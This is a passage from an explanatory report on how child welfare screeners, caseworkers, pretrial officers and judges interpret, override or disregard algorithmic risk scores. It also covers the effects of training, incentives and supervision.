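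The screeners had an advantage over the radiologist, who has to judge a suggestion from the same image as the tool. The screeners had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, and Kawakami and colleagues saw them use this knowledge. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the model had counted the child's father, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, families had high scores after a string of reports, and the screeners concluded that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite.

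Overrides may also have made decisions fairer. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny's staff reduced racial bias in the tool's recommendations by overriding them.

These findings don't show that interpretive training is unnecessary, because all the screeners lacked it. Screeners with that training might have caught more wrong scores or rejected fewer correct ones.

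### Three hours of training in Colorado

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, did receive training in how to interpret the score from a similar tool. All of them took a mandatory three-hour course before using it. The course taught them that the score came from past child welfare and public benefits records, did not take the current report into account, and did not oblige them to do anything.

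In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of these caseworkers discussed 207 reports about children. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score. The teams that could see it discussed each case and reached a view before looking at the score, then made a final decision.

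The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. Caseworkers took the score as confirmation when it matched the team's view, and usually explained why the tool must be wrong when it didn't. One said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." The study found no clear statistical relation between scores and decisions, but it had too few cases to rule out that the odds of an investigation were up to about 80% higher for a child who scored ten points more.

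Caseworkers had not learned some of what the training covered. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records. Some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. They also found scores in the middle of the range useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen showed the chance of removal for each score, but nobody discussed these percentages. At the time, a score below 9 meant a chance of less than 5% that the child would be removed from home within two years, and even the top score of 20 meant a chance of only 35%.

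The caseworkers may have applied other lessons too broadly. The course had taught them that the score ignored the current report, and they often dismissed a score for that reason. This was a good reason when the report described a fresh injury. But the score ignores the current report in every case, so this can't help anyone decide which scores to take seriously.

Eiermann and colleagues can't tell whether the course led the caseworkers to rely so little on the score, because everyone in the study took it. The order of events may have mattered as much, since the teams had agreed on an answer before they saw the score. The researchers also did not establish which decisions were right, so their results don't show whether the caseworkers should have relied on the score more.

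### Practising critical use

The closest thing to a test of training for this work is an online experiment in *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023). Most research on reliance compares each decision with a known right answer, but in child welfare there often isn't one. If the county closes a case, it may never learn whether the child was in danger, and if it removes a child, nobody can see what would have happened at home. The model also predicts outcomes such as removal within two years, while a screener may want to know whether the child is safe tonight.

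The researchers therefore defined a different goal, critical use, in which a person weighs a prediction against knowledge that she has and the model lacks. This goal focuses on how she reaches an answer rather than whether the answer is right.

In the randomised experiment, novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment using an AI model's predictions. They gained experience much faster than they would have on the job, and their mistakes harmed no one. Like example-based onboarding, the practice taught through cases, but these cases included written accounts of each family's situation, which the model could not use.

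The novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they had used the accounts to learn when to rely on a prediction. This is encouraging for agencies, since a new screener could practise on old cases before taking a live call.

How encouraging this result is depends on how good the experienced workers are. Allegheny's staff had overridden wrong scores more often than right ones, which makes them a reasonable model to copy. But in the study of bail judges, years of experience didn't distinguish the judges who beat the algorithm from those who did worse than a coin toss. If novices had learned to disagree with the tool as the average bail judge does, the training would have made their decisions worse. The experiment also measured what people did in an online exercise, not while taking hotline calls.

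*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that members of the team were involving Allegheny's workers in designing training materials before the experiment was published. Trainers need to settle what a good decision is before they can teach it, and the workers can help them do that.

### What can outweigh training

Even a well-trained official may have good reasons of her own not to do what the course taught. Judges in Kentucky stand for election, and Virginia's legislature decides whether to reappoint the state's judges. Stevenson and Doleac point to the common belief that voters punish a judge when someone she releases commits a crime, but may not notice when she jails someone harmless.

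In New Jersey, by contrast, governors appoint the judges, and two governors in a row supported reform. When the state introduced a risk tool as part of a wider change to its bail law, the jail population fell sharply. So much changed at once that the drop can't be attributed entirely to the tool or the appointments, but it fits the idea that judges follow a tool more readily when it is safe for them to do so.

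Fear of blame also affects the officials who prepare the scores. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, most of them in Virginia. There, pretrial officers calculate a defendant's score and may override the tool's recommendation before it reaches the judge. One officer recommended against release for anyone charged with rape, whatever the tool advised, so that nobody could blame the officer's agency if the judge released the defendant and he attacked someone. The officer had not misunderstood the tool, so a course on how to use it would not have addressed the reason for the override.

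Judges may use the score as protection. The 27 judges Esthappan interviewed cited scores selectively, to justify harsher conditions. Such a judge might appear to rely too much on high scores and too little on low ones, even though she had decided before looking at the score.

Supervisors can limit this kind of discretion, but staff find ways around the limits. Virginia tells pretrial officers to override no more than 15% of recommendations. Some officers add written remarks that steer the judge without recording a formal override, so a log of overrides would not include these cases. Supervisors also have to make sure that staff apply their training. One officer told Riley that officers were trained to count a defendant as employed if he works 20 hours a week, but a colleague in the same agency used 30. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres, where Riley thinks it is easier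 to train staff and check their work.

Working with a tool under supervision can also be a form of training. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes a child-welfare agency where teams used a tool called 7ei whenever they discussed a case. Caseworkers came to trust the tool and learned from both it and their colleagues' expertise. But 11 of the 20 people interviewed said 7ei added tasks to an already heavy workload.

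Judges have even less time. Staff told Esthappan that pretrial hearings usually last about five minutes, and some only 30 seconds. In that time the judge hears the score, the prosecutor and the defence, and then decides. A course could teach her to ask which facts produced a high score, but she would need a longer hearing to do it.

Finally, the tool may lack information that the official has. Training can teach a screener to notice this, as the novices learned to do, but then she has to override the score each time. An agency can sometimes improve the tool instead. In 2018, at the staff's request, Allegheny added the type of allegation to its model. Screeners choose from broad categories such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict", so the model still has no input for whether two parents are reporting each other out of spite.
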